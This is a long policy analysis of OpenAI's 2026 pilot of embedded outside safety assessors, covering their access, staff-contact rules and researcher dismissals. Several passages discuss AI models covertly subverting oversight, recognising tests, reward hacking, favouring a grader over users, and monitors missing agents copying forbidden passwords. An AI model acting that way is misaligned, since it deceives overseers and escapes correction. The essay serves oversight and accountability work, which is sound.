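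Of Apollo's three points, the one about procedures is the best reason to have evaluators inside the company, since a company cannot easily convey its working habits to people outside. It could provide raw reasoning and activations in an isolated environment without embedding anyone. Apollo had an interest in the conclusion, because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but METR's findings at Anthropic are good evidence for the point about procedures.

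The underlying argument is older than the pledge. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that auditors need more than black-box access, the ability to send a system inputs and read its outputs. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, co-wrote the paper, and Apollo cited it in its September argument.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) offered a reasonable reply at the time, defending black-box access as the necessary minimum, with fewer risks than deeper access. It leaves open when auditors need more. One claimed advantage is that black-box results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is no longer a safe assumption about models that recognise tests, so Casper and colleagues' case is stronger now than when they made it.

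### Whether any standards exist

OpenAI has said that no standards exist for embedded evaluations. This is true if a standard means terms for embedding evaluators that governments or AI companies in general have adopted. The open letter and GovAI's recommendations are proposals. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its principles as a minimal starting point rather than a complete framework.

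Official documents mostly address matters other than employee-like access. An international network of government bodies has agreed on guidance for third-party evaluators, but it covers automated tests. Australia published it in July as *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use qualified independent evaluators, and a law in Illinois requires large developers to have an annual independent audit. Neither requirement gives outsiders the right to work inside a company with an employee's access. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called third-party assessment of the most advanced models "relatively nascent".

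OpenAI had precedents to follow, and its statement is misleading if it suggests otherwise. AEF-1 was almost a year old when the November pilot began, and METR had already applied it to an assessment that included OpenAI. Anthropic's agreement had been public for a month. Other industries also have detailed rules. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, for example, the bank must give the inspectors workstations in a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems. OpenAI had to settle many details itself because there was no formal standard, but that does not explain why it should settle them at a lower level than these precedents suggest.

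The letter, the GovAI paper and Anthropic's agreement are close on the central question, since all three compare evaluators with staff who assess similar risks. This similarity is slightly less impressive than it looks, because some of the same people were involved. Stephen Casper and Markus Anderljung, for example, both signed the letter and co-wrote the GovAI paper.

The letter's signatories and Charnock and colleagues disagree more about how closely a company may control an evaluator. The signatories want candid one-on-one conversations with staff and narrower non-disclosure agreements. Charnock and colleagues also recommend broad access to staff, but their possible safeguards include supervising evaluators, separating them physically from unrelated work, and keeping non-disclosure agreements. They also mention clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication. Such a clause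 would badly weaken the letter's promise of public findings, since a company could use it after seeing a critical draft. It also fits poorly with the paper's recommendation of detailed public reports at least every three months.

Another disagreement concerns what evaluators should investigate. Apollo wants them to verify or disprove specific claims by the developer. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it proposes four claims about subversion:

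- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The company would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

Evaluators would need deep access to check these demanding claims. But Charnock and colleagues want evaluators eventually to look beyond specific claims for "unknown unknowns", which is closer to what Amodei proposed.

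### Good reasons for limits

Even sympathetic researchers accept that evaluators cannot have unlimited access. The most obvious reason is that an attacker who stole an evaluator's credentials might be able to copy a model or remove its safeguards. This risk is partly an argument for embedding evaluators, since a company can protect sensitive systems better on its own premises and devices than over the internet.

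Trade secrets are harder to protect. An evaluator in the office may overhear conversations about unrelated projects or learn how engineers solve problems, and redaction cannot remove that knowledge afterwards. Companies can require a cooling-off period before an evaluator joins a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait one year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues argue that, with strong enough rules, evaluators could in some respects pose less risk than employees, who may be free to move directly to a rival.

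The privacy of staff and customers also deserves protection. Internal messages may contain personal matters unrelated to safety, and employees may tell an evaluator about worries they have not raised with management. A report that identified these employees could damage their careers. Protecting privacy is a reason to remove names and irrelevant details, but a poor reason to have a manager attend every conversation, because that would expose employees to the person most able to punish them.

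Companies also worry that a court could make them hand over an evaluator's notes, as a US court once ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While embedding remains voluntary, only companies that agree to it take this risk. Charnock and colleagues propose agreed procedures for handling legal demands, but accept that developers will largely have to bear the risk, because an assessment that could never reveal anything embarrassing would provide little assurance.

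Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) note in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators need to keep some test questions private. A developer that knew the questions could prepare a model for them, deliberately or not. Company laptops protect the developer's secrets but may expose the evaluator's questions to the developer.

Most of these concerns justify controls on how evaluators handle information and what information leaves OpenAI. They are much weaker reasons to withhold relevant evidence from evaluators altogether. If OpenAI's own safety staff don't face the same restriction, OpenAI should have a specific reason for imposing it on outsiders and should tell them that reason.

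### A checklist

The first three rows below follow from the comparison with an employee, and the fourth from Amodei's wish for evaluators who report incidents. The last two rely more on the open letter and Altman's use of the word "independent", so failing to meet either one is slightly weaker evidence of a broken pledge.

| Item | What evaluators should have |
|---|---|
| Systems | Continuing use of the internal-only models, checkpoints, raw chains of thought and monitoring tools that OpenAI's own risk assessors use |
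| Records | Agent logs, incident reports and records of training and testing, with a reason from OpenAI for each refusal |
| People | Private conversations with relevant staff, including follow-up questions |
| Choice of questions | Freedom to pursue unexpected findings beyond the original plan |
| Publication | Control over their conclusions and a right to describe their access; redactions only on narrow grounds, with a right to say when one matters |
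| Independence | No control by OpenAI, no payment that depends on findings and no retaliation; public disclosure of other ties, including recent jobs and job offers |

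## What OpenAI's November pilot grants each assessor

OpenAI announced its pilot on 16 November 2026, nine weeks after Altman's post. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. Mowshowitz thought all four were good picks, though he had many complaints about the terms.

In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, OpenAI offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documents, as well as discussions with the researchers and engineers who did the work. OpenAI bases each assessor's access on what the particular evaluation needs, so no assessor automatically gets all of this. Under the pilot, the assessor and OpenAI agree on a question before OpenAI grants the access needed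 to answer it, whereas an employee who assesses risks has standing access and can decide later what to look for.

OpenAI said the initial assessments would focus on alignment and on safeguards for models during training and internal use. That focus is sensible because the Hugging Face incident happened in an internal test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI never planned to release. But none of the four assignments centres on the jailbreak and misuse tests in Ahmad's September programme.

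### Apollo: could a model work against its developers unnoticed?

Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo had three days for GPT-6 Astra. The team is investigating whether models try to undermine the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control.

Before the pilot, Apollo had proposed four claims about subversion, covering training, testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI let Apollo examine those same four claims. This is a real concession, because a company that wanted a flattering result would be unlikely to choose claims this sweeping. A single clear attempt at subversion during internal use would disprove one of them.

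Apollo will work in two stages. For the first, OpenAI promised the following:

- selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints
- relevant training data and evaluation results
- records of training interventions, presumably the changes staff made to correct a model's behaviour
- monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged
- researchers who can provide context
- the tools and computing power for independent tests

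These resources suit the claim about training well. If an agent breaks a rule, hides it and still receives full marks from the automatic scorer, training has rewarded covert rule-breaking, whatever OpenAI intended. Apollo Research could look for such cases in the training data, then test successive checkpoints to see whether the habit grew. In earlier joint work with OpenAI, Apollo showed that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' requests or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership.

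The claim about internal use is much harder to check with this list. An assessor who sees only the behaviour that monitors flagged can count the known attempts at subversion but cannot rule out others. To rule them out, Apollo would have to search a good sample of the activity that no monitor flagged. The first-stage list does not mention such a sample, though the second stage may provide one. Without it, Apollo could find only that OpenAI's monitors had recorded no successful subversion, which is a much weaker claim than the one it set out to test.

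The words "selected" and "relevant" matter for similar reasons. Six people cannot read everything OpenAI produces in training, so somebody has to choose what they read. If OpenAI alone chooses, Apollo's conclusions apply only to the material Apollo received.

### METR: what went wrong in the largest training run?

METR has more freedom to choose its questions. In the first phase, it will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, and the two sides agreed on access, resources and safety arrangements, but METR sets its own priorities within those limits.

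METR can sample checkpoints from the run. It also gets "rollouts", the records of a model's individual attempts at tasks in training and testing, and the records of OpenAI's monitoring for misalignment. If METR notices an agent doing something odd in one rollout, it can search for the same behaviour in others and check whether the monitors flagged it. It can then run elicitation experiments, which try to provoke the behaviour, and compare checkpoints to find when it first appeared. METR can revise its searches and experiments as it goes, so it does not have to know in advance what it will find.

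This is a clear improvement on the Hugging Face investigation, in which METR could not query the model involved. METR can now run its own experiments, though OpenAI still sets the overall limits.

That boundary would be a serious problem if the next incident came from outside the largest run, because METR's freedom is limited to that run even if the evidence leads beyond it. A smaller run can also go wrong, and so can a finished model that staff use every day. The largest run is still probably the best single choice, because it is likely to involve one of OpenAI's most capable models.

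OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, following a recent exercise in which METR stress-tested the company's monitors.

Six METR staff have much broader access at Anthropic than METR has in OpenAI's pilot. Because the assessor is the same, OpenAI cannot easily explain its narrower terms by doubts about METR's competence or discretion. METR's capacity might be part of the explanation, since it is a small organisation and may not have had another six people to send.

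### Transluce: are OpenAI's own tests any good?

Transluce is assessing OpenAI's tests rather than its models. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of the company's post-training alignment evaluations, which OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from a large amount of text, when developers shape how it behaves.

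The job matters because OpenAI's safety cases need evidence that a model does not deceive people, and much of that evidence presumably comes from tests like these. If the tests are poor, a weak safety case can look strong.

Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and can read raw chains of thought. They can review selected evaluations, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. They can also run some of their own tools and tests on the models.

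The last permission is especially useful because it lets Transluce compare its results with OpenAI's. If a Transluce test reveals deception in a model that passed OpenAI's test, then OpenAI's test missed something. If neither test finds deception, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may have recognised both as tests. The training transcripts could help here, because a model that cheats more often in ordinary training tasks than in an alignment test may be behaving well in the test only because it recognises it.

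Six weeks is a short time for all this, especially with Christmas and New Year falling before the period ends in about mid-January. Transluce also sees only "select" OpenAI evaluations, so it may be able to say that those tests were good, but not the rest. And it cannot publish results about internal-only models, so the public gains much less from its access to one.

Transluce and its staff are not accepting payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace, which an assessor working on site could hardly refuse.

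### Goodfire: what is happening inside the models?

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. It will embed interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own software platform to analyse models' internals. The main purpose is to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment.

OpenAI says the primary audience for Goodfire's findings is its own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz thought this looked "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he was glad OpenAI was getting the help.

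He is probably right, and the distinction matters for the pledge. A consultant who finds a fault in a training run and helps repair it has made the model safer. But Amodei proposed that outsiders check on a company, and that is what Altman endorsed. Goodfire's work serves that purpose only to the extent that Goodfire tells people outside OpenAI what it found.

This is unfortunate, because Goodfire's methods could help reveal when a model recognises a test without stating it in its output. Goodfire's assignment is the best suited to this, but it also puts the least emphasis on informing the public.

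Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire, and Mowshowitz cites a report by the technology news site The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Turning down that much money is some evidence that Goodfire wants to remain independent. It could also mean that Goodfire expects to be worth more later, partly through work for companies like OpenAI.

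### The four assignments compared

A dash means that the detail is unconfirmed.

| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would safeguards detect it? | What misaligned behaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | What do models' internals reveal about problems in training? |
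| Staff | Six | – | Number not stated; OpenAI approves each person | Interpretability researchers; number – |
| Duration | Four months | – | Six weeks from early December | – |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | Checkpoints from the chosen run | A handful, at least one internal-only, with raw chains of thought | Model internals; which models – |
| Records | Training data, test results, training interventions and flagged behaviour | Rollouts and misalignment monitoring records from the run | Selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | – |
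| Payment | – | – | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | – |
| Main audience | OpenAI and the public, through two reports | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI and the public | OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

### Requests for more access

Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI's own researchers presumably need permission for some systems too, since large companies restrict sensitive systems internally. But an assessor who starts with a handful of models and a selection of tests will need permission for many things that an employee can open without asking.

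The pilot's short length makes this worse. If OpenAI takes a week to answer a request, Transluce loses a sixth of its pilot even if the answer is yes, while an employee can wait the week and then continue the work.

Transluce did win a useful protection. It will report what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. OpenAI cannot refuse an important request in secret, and readers of the final report should be able to tell whether a gap in the evidence was OpenAI's choice. This puts some pressure on OpenAI to be generous, but only after the assessment, when it is too late to examine what the company withheld.

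Apollo's arrangement also has limits that OpenAI agreed to in advance. Apollo calls them "scoped rules of access" and considers it essential that it can explain publicly what they are.

### Working on the premises

OpenAI's protocols provide for a secure, on-site environment. For Transluce, this means working in a temporary workspace at OpenAI, on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI supplies. OpenAI does not have to send its most sensitive material to outside computers, which is probably why it was willing to share internal models and raw reasoning.

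OpenAI may be able to see any private tests Transluce runs on this equipment. This is a drawback for Transluce, which hopes to return, because tests OpenAI has seen would be less informative the second time.

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee before the pilot begins, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Most of this is reasonable, since OpenAI screens its own staff too and a person with access to unreleased models could do great damage. But the company being assessed should not be able to reject someone for being too critical. Transluce lists what the screening covers but doesn't say whether OpenAI may reject someone for other reasons.

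The protocols also cover conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods between jobs. A cooling-off period can protect OpenAI by keeping an assessor who has just seen its training methods from joining a rival. It can also protect the assessment by keeping assessors from taking a job at OpenAI soon afterward, which gives them less reason to write a mild report. Only the second kind makes the findings more trustworthy, so outsiders need to know which moves a rule restricts as well as how long it lasts.

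### What the assessors and critics made of the terms

Transluce, one of the assessors, said that embedding would give it internal information that outside evaluators had not generally had, but that this was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. This is strong evidence because Transluce had negotiated the terms and knew them in detail. It also had an interest in keeping a good relationship with OpenAI, which would decide on its requests and whether it could return. Its post is dated 13 November, so it was probably not reacting to criticism of the announcement.

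Apollo Research was less direct. It wrote that it was excited about the pilot, but called it a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations, a title that suggests it considered the work unfinished. In September, Apollo had argued that meaningful external testing requires "employee-equivalent access", so in accepting scoped access it settled for less than it had said was necessary. It had decent reasons to accept, since four months with checkpoints and training records could teach it far more than another few days with a finished model, and refusing would not have got it better terms.

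Some critics outside the pilot were harsher. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had "very narrow scopes" and objected to the limits on contact with staff and the lack of access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system.

Tomek Korbak went further and questioned whether OpenAI still meant to keep the promise. He had worked on safety at OpenAI, where he was the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI fired him and two other safety employees in the autumn, and the three later said they feared the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. After the announcement, Korbak wrote that Altman's post now looked like "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk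 back".

His dismissal gives him a reason to think badly of OpenAI, so his account of its motives calls for some caution. But his argument about the terms does not depend on those motives. Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors have employee-level access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". Each of the four agreements assigns a specific job. METR's is the loosest, but it still limits METR to a single run.

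On 28 November, Mowshowitz wrote that people should be happy that OpenAI was voluntarily allowing valuable investigations by credible groups, but should also say clearly that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. He hoped OpenAI would use it as a step toward something better. He called it an "excellent sign" that OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

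Both halves of that judgement are right, though the first is easy to overlook in an argument about a broken promise. Before the pledge, Apollo could not compare Astra's reasoning with that of the previous model. Under the pilot, outsiders can follow a model through its training and look for when a problem began. OpenAI may have kept the pledge less fully than Altman implied, but it may still have done more than most AI companies ever have.

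### OpenAI's defence

Lama Ahmad, who now leads OpenAI's work on "frontier assurances", replied to the critics that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models", and that these were the most important for assessing key safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, also responded, saying that OpenAI expected to "deepen these relationships over time" and share what it learned so that the industry could develop good practices, according to NPR.

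Ahmad describes the access fairly. Raw chains of thought, unreleased models and checkpoints from the largest reinforcement learning run are all sensitive, and OpenAI had good commercial reasons to keep them private. But her reply doesn't address the critics' objection. They mostly accepted that the access was deep in places, and objected that it was narrow. An assessor with deep access to one part of the company can still miss a problem in another.

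It also matters who decides which safety claims are "key". This is a small worry for Apollo's work, because Apollo proposed the claims itself, but a larger one for the pilot as a whole, because few people in June would have listed anything like the July attack on Hugging Face.

Raila's answer is more persuasive. OpenAI called the pilot its first phase, and Altman's post set no start date, so the company did not have to provide everything by November. Starting small also lets OpenAI test whether its secure environment works, and lets the assessors learn which records they need, before either side commits to a year-long arrangement.

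Transluce's agreement offers some support for this defence. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a more complete assessment of the alignment evaluations, using "broader and deeper embedded access". This is more specific than a spokesperson's hope, but it is still an intention, and the two sides have not settled the details. The planned assessment also covers the same subject as the pilot, so even a generous version might give Transluce excellent access to OpenAI's tests and little access to anything else.

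Anthropic's example weakens the case for going slowly. METR's staff began getting access there within five weeks of Amodei's essay, while OpenAI took nine weeks to announce narrower access. OpenAI may have had more to arrange, with four organisations instead of one, but it could have given one team broad access and limited the others to specific tasks, as Anthropic did.

The defence therefore depends on what OpenAI does next. If it widens the assessors' access in 2027, especially by letting at least one team follow evidence wherever it leads, the November pilot was a cautious beginning. If each new phase gives assessors another set of specific jobs, Korbak's reading will look correct. The early signs were poor. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot.

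## Rules on talking to employees

Apollo's six assessors can run their own tests on unreleased OpenAI models, but they can discuss company information freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance ("whitelisted"). OpenAI also controls what happens when anyone else approaches the assessors, and limits what they can publish from a conversation. Critics say that rules like these hinder deep audits. Their case is good, but some of the rules are more reasonable than they first sound.

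### From first contact to publication

The whitelist's effect depends mostly on how many employees it includes. If it covers everyone who works on training, alignment tests and monitoring, Apollo will rarely need to speak to anyone else, but if it covers only a few senior people whom OpenAI trusts to be tactful, Apollo will mostly hear the company's official view.

An employee who is not on the list can still approach an assessor, but the assessor must then involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, as NPR reported from Apollo's outline of its terms. The employee can then keep the matter from OpenAI only by dropping it. Although someone with a routine question about test software may not mind, an employee who thinks a manager hid a bad result will mind a great deal, especially if the notice might reach that manager.

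OpenAI told NPR that assessors can also ask to talk to employees who are not on the whitelist. If a training record shows that an engineer changed how a model was rewarded, for example, Apollo can ask to talk to that engineer. This right is useful, but assessors can use it only when they already know whom to ask for.

Under the last rule, Apollo cannot publish information based on conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it ("attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, according to an Apollo thread that Mowshowitz quotes.

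Some rule of this kind makes sense. Employees misremember things, repeat gossip and sometimes hold grudges, and a report that relied on one person's word would be easy to dismiss. It is odd, though, that one of the two ways to confirm a claim depends on OpenAI, the company the claim is about. OpenAI will presumably attest more quickly to facts that make it look careful than to facts that don't. Apollo's right to disclose refusals offsets some of this bias, because a refusal looks bad. But if readers learn only that OpenAI would not confirm something about its monitoring, they can't tell whether Apollo had heard about a trivial bug or about a monitor that had been off for a month.

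Apollo also has to tell OpenAI what it heard in order to request an attestation. Even whitelisted employees therefore have limited confidentiality. If only three of them knew a fact, OpenAI can probably work out who mentioned it.

Independent confirmation avoids both problems and will probably be more useful. Apollo can use an employee's remark over lunch to decide where to look, find the evidence in OpenAI's records or reproduce the behaviour in its own tests, and then publish that evidence without relying on the remark. This only works if Apollo has access to the evidence.

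### Which assessors the rules cover

Most public information about these rules comes from Apollo, and it is less clear how far they apply to the other three assessors.

| Rule | Assessors it is known to cover |
|---|---|
| Free discussion of company information only with whitelisted employees | Apollo |
| Notice to OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone else | Apollo |
| Right to request conversations with other employees | Assessors in general, according to OpenAI |
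| Attestation or independent confirmation before publication | Apollo; probably the others too, since OpenAI lists "Employee discussions and attestation" among the pilot's general protocols |

The terms that Transluce published do not mention interviews with staff. Its assessors will have some contact with employees during their six weeks, since Transluce has a contact at OpenAI who hears complaints about access and someone will have to show its team how the systems work, but answering practical questions is different from giving an interview. OpenAI's description of METR's access likewise lists checkpoints and records but not conversations. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and would be very hard to do without talking to them.

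This fits what Sydney Von Arx told NPR, that only two of the assessors "seem to really be allowed to talk to employees". Apollo is clearly one, and Goodfire is the most likely candidate for the other. She was right to say "seem", because OpenAI's general description of the pilot includes discussions with staff, and METR or Transluce may get some of these in practice.

She also complained that the assessors had narrow scopes and no access to Slack. She asked people to imagine an "employee" who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with whitelisted co-workers. This is a strong objection to Altman's choice of words, since no ordinary employee works under those restrictions.

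Her complaints are also connected, because restricting conversations further limits what an assessor with a narrow scope can learn. Such an assessor sees only part of the company, and the easiest way to find out about a problem in another part is for an employee there to mention it.

### What conversations and old messages add

Files contain only what someone chose to record. The record of a training intervention might show that staff changed a reward on a certain day because a model was cheating. The engineer who made the change could add that the cheating had been visible for three weeks, that two earlier fixes had failed, and that nobody had checked whether the model had found a different way to cheat. These details may be missing from the record just because no form had a place for them, not because the engineer hid them.

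Testing a model cannot show how staff respond when a monitor raises an alert, which is part of why Apollo Research wanted evaluators inside the company. Documents may not show it either. A procedure may require staff to investigate every serious alert within a day, but the people on the rota know whether an alert on a Friday evening waits until Monday, and whether a junior researcher who wanted to stop a training run would feel able to say so.

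Employees also "help you find your blind spots", Von Arx said. For example, an outside assessor who has spent a month analysing one monitor may not know that it does not cover the newer software most agents now run on. An employee could point this out in a minute.

A message archive is valuable for other reasons. Colleagues wrote the messages for one another, usually without expecting an outsider to read them, and each message has a date, so the archive is good evidence of who knew what, and when. Those questions were central after the Hugging Face incident, and people answering them from memory months later may get the dates wrong or shade their answers in their own favour. An assessor can also search an archive by subject and find a worried engineer without knowing the engineer's name, which would solve the main problem with OpenAI's offer to consider requests for particular employees.

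Messages are a poor substitute for conversations, though, because they are full of jokes, abbreviations and arguments that continued in a meeting. Someone who read "the monitor is useless again" would need to ask whether the writer was reporting a serious safety problem or was just tired.

OpenAI has good reasons to be careful about giving outsiders access to its Slack. Access could expose private information and trade secrets, and staff who knew that outsiders could read their messages might move their frankest discussions to phone calls, which would make the archive less useful to everyone, including OpenAI. Most of these concerns would not apply to a searchable copy of only the channels about alignment and monitoring for the months under review. OpenAI's reply to the critics, as NPR reported it, did not address Slack.

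In its reply, OpenAI said that assessors could ask to talk to more employees, and that there was a process for getting statements from the company about things assessors had learned informally. This shows that the whitelist is not final and that OpenAI expects assessors to learn things outside arranged interviews. But both procedures require the assessor to go to OpenAI, so they are least useful when an employee wants to tell an assessor something the company would prefer to keep quiet.

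### An invented example

This case and its numbers are invented. Dana is an engineer at OpenAI who tests the software that monitors the company's agents. She is not on Apollo's whitelist. In October she ran a test in which agents copied passwords they were not supposed to touch, and the monitor missed 30 of 100 cases. Her team then made the test easier, and the monitor caught nearly everything. The documents Apollo received included only the second result. Dana thinks Apollo should know about the first, since one of the claims it is examining is that OpenAI would detect a model's subversive reasoning.

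Dana stops one of the assessors in a corridor and says that she is worried about the monitoring results. The assessor has to interrupt her and explain that OpenAI must be told before they continue. Apollo could lose the tip at this point, because Dana may decide that the matter is not worth the trouble. The assessor would then know only that she was worried about the monitoring results. If she had known the rule beforehand, she might never have approached the assessor.

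If she agrees to continue, OpenAI will know that she approached Apollo, even though she has not yet revealed anything. OpenAI may clear the conversation the same afternoon or take two weeks, which is about an eighth of Apollo's time at the company. It may also suggest that Apollo speak to the head of her team, who approved the easier test.

When the conversation finally happens, Dana describes both tests. Apollo cannot publish her account without other support, so it looks for the first result in the records it has. If the result is there, Apollo can report the failure based on the record, and the rules have worked acceptably. If not, Apollo can ask OpenAI for the missing record or an attestation, and OpenAI may provide either. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that OpenAI would not confirm something relevant to its monitoring, but readers may never learn about the 30 missed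 cases.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated ten months before the pilot, also lets employees such as Dana report safety concerns anonymously through an "Integrity Line". The company's compliance team reviews each concern with relevant experts and can pass it to senior leadership or to the Safety and Security Committee. This would protect Dana's identity better than talking in the corridor did. But the policy describes the review as a check on whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and explicitly not as a formal investigation. The policy does not provide for passing the concern to an outside assessor.

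Under the policy, employees are also always free to report concerns to outside authorities, including Congress and the California attorney general, without telling OpenAI first. The policy does not list assessors among these authorities, and its examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure of confidential information to third parties. Dana can therefore describe the failed test to a congressional committee without notifying OpenAI, but not to an embedded assessor. OpenAI wrote the policy before it had embedded assessors and may not have intended this result. A short amendment could add assessors to the list.

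Now suppose the assessor has the ordinary access of an OpenAI employee who works on risk. While reading the monitoring team's Slack channel, the assessor sees Dana's October message about the 30 missed cases, walks over to her desk and asks what happened. Dana shows the assessor both results. This might take an hour, and nobody has to notify the company or decide whether the conversation can go ahead.

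The tip could still get lost if Dana never posted the message, or if she was as wary of a colleague as of an outsider. An ordinary employee who learned about the failed test also could not publish it. Employee access is much better for finding problems, but the pilot's rules at least give Apollo a way to tell the public. This is why the researchers who signed September's open letter wanted evaluators to have both candid one-on-one conversations and control over their reports.

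OpenAI could get much closer to that without giving up its secrets. It could let any employee speak to an assessor in confidence, and become involved only when the assessor wants to publish something. Apollo's assessors already handle unreleased models and sensitive training data, so hearing about a failed test from Dana would add little risk of a leak. The notice rule may help OpenAI keep conversations on the agreed subject, but it is hard to see how that justifies discouraging someone like her.

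### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees deciding whether to approach an assessor this winter also had recent dismissals to consider. On 1 October, about six weeks before the pilot's announcement, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Korbak, who had been METR's contact at OpenAI; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident; and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

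The *Journal*'s story was about the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI was less specific. Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" and broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe.

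On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied telling The Information about problems with monitoring GPT-6 Astra, the subject of an article it published on 1 September. The letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors.

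Each of them also posted a separate account. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so.

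Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

OpenAI rejected this in a post on X on 9 October, saying that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told *Fortune*, which published Forlini's article, that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

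Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three and cited the handling of information as the reason. Korbak's role as METR's contact is also well established. Only Korbak and Wang have described the reasons OpenAI gave them in private. Korbak's account is plausible because it fits the *Journal*'s report about an outside safety organisation, but OpenAI has not publicly confirmed it. If Wang's account is accurate, METR was not the stated reason for all three dismissals.

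The two sides disagree about whether the three employees broke the rules and whether that was the real reason OpenAI fired them. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported their allegation that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the three shared and what their instructions allowed. OpenAI has not disclosed specific violations, which makes its case hard to assess, but companies often keep quiet about individual dismissals even when they have good grounds.

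The letter also claimed that the dismissals, and the way people inside and outside the company had talked about them, had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang went further, writing that anyone at OpenAI who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. The three were in a good position to hear from worried colleagues, but they also had an obvious interest in making the claim. There was a lot of open dissent at OpenAI before the dismissals. Curi described researchers who criticised a political group that OpenAI's president was funding, and staff who said they had helped push the company towards supporting regulation. But people who spoke out in September may not have felt as free to do so in November, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has measured any change.

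Who is right may not matter much for the pilot. Dana can't know whether Korbak broke a rule, but she knows that a colleague whose job was to talk to outside evaluators was dismissed, and that he says it was because of how he talked to them. She would be sensible to be cautious even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for dismissing him.

A clear whitelist could help approved employees by giving them permission to talk to assessors. If it also specifies what they may discuss, it gives them some protection against a later accusation that they shared too much. But it makes other employees' position worse, because it confirms that OpenAI has not authorised them to have these conversations.

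The three had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors "much more limited access and scope". OpenAI did not end that work, and there is no public evidence that it used the dismissals to justify the limits on access in the November pilot.

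## Rules on publishing what the assessors find

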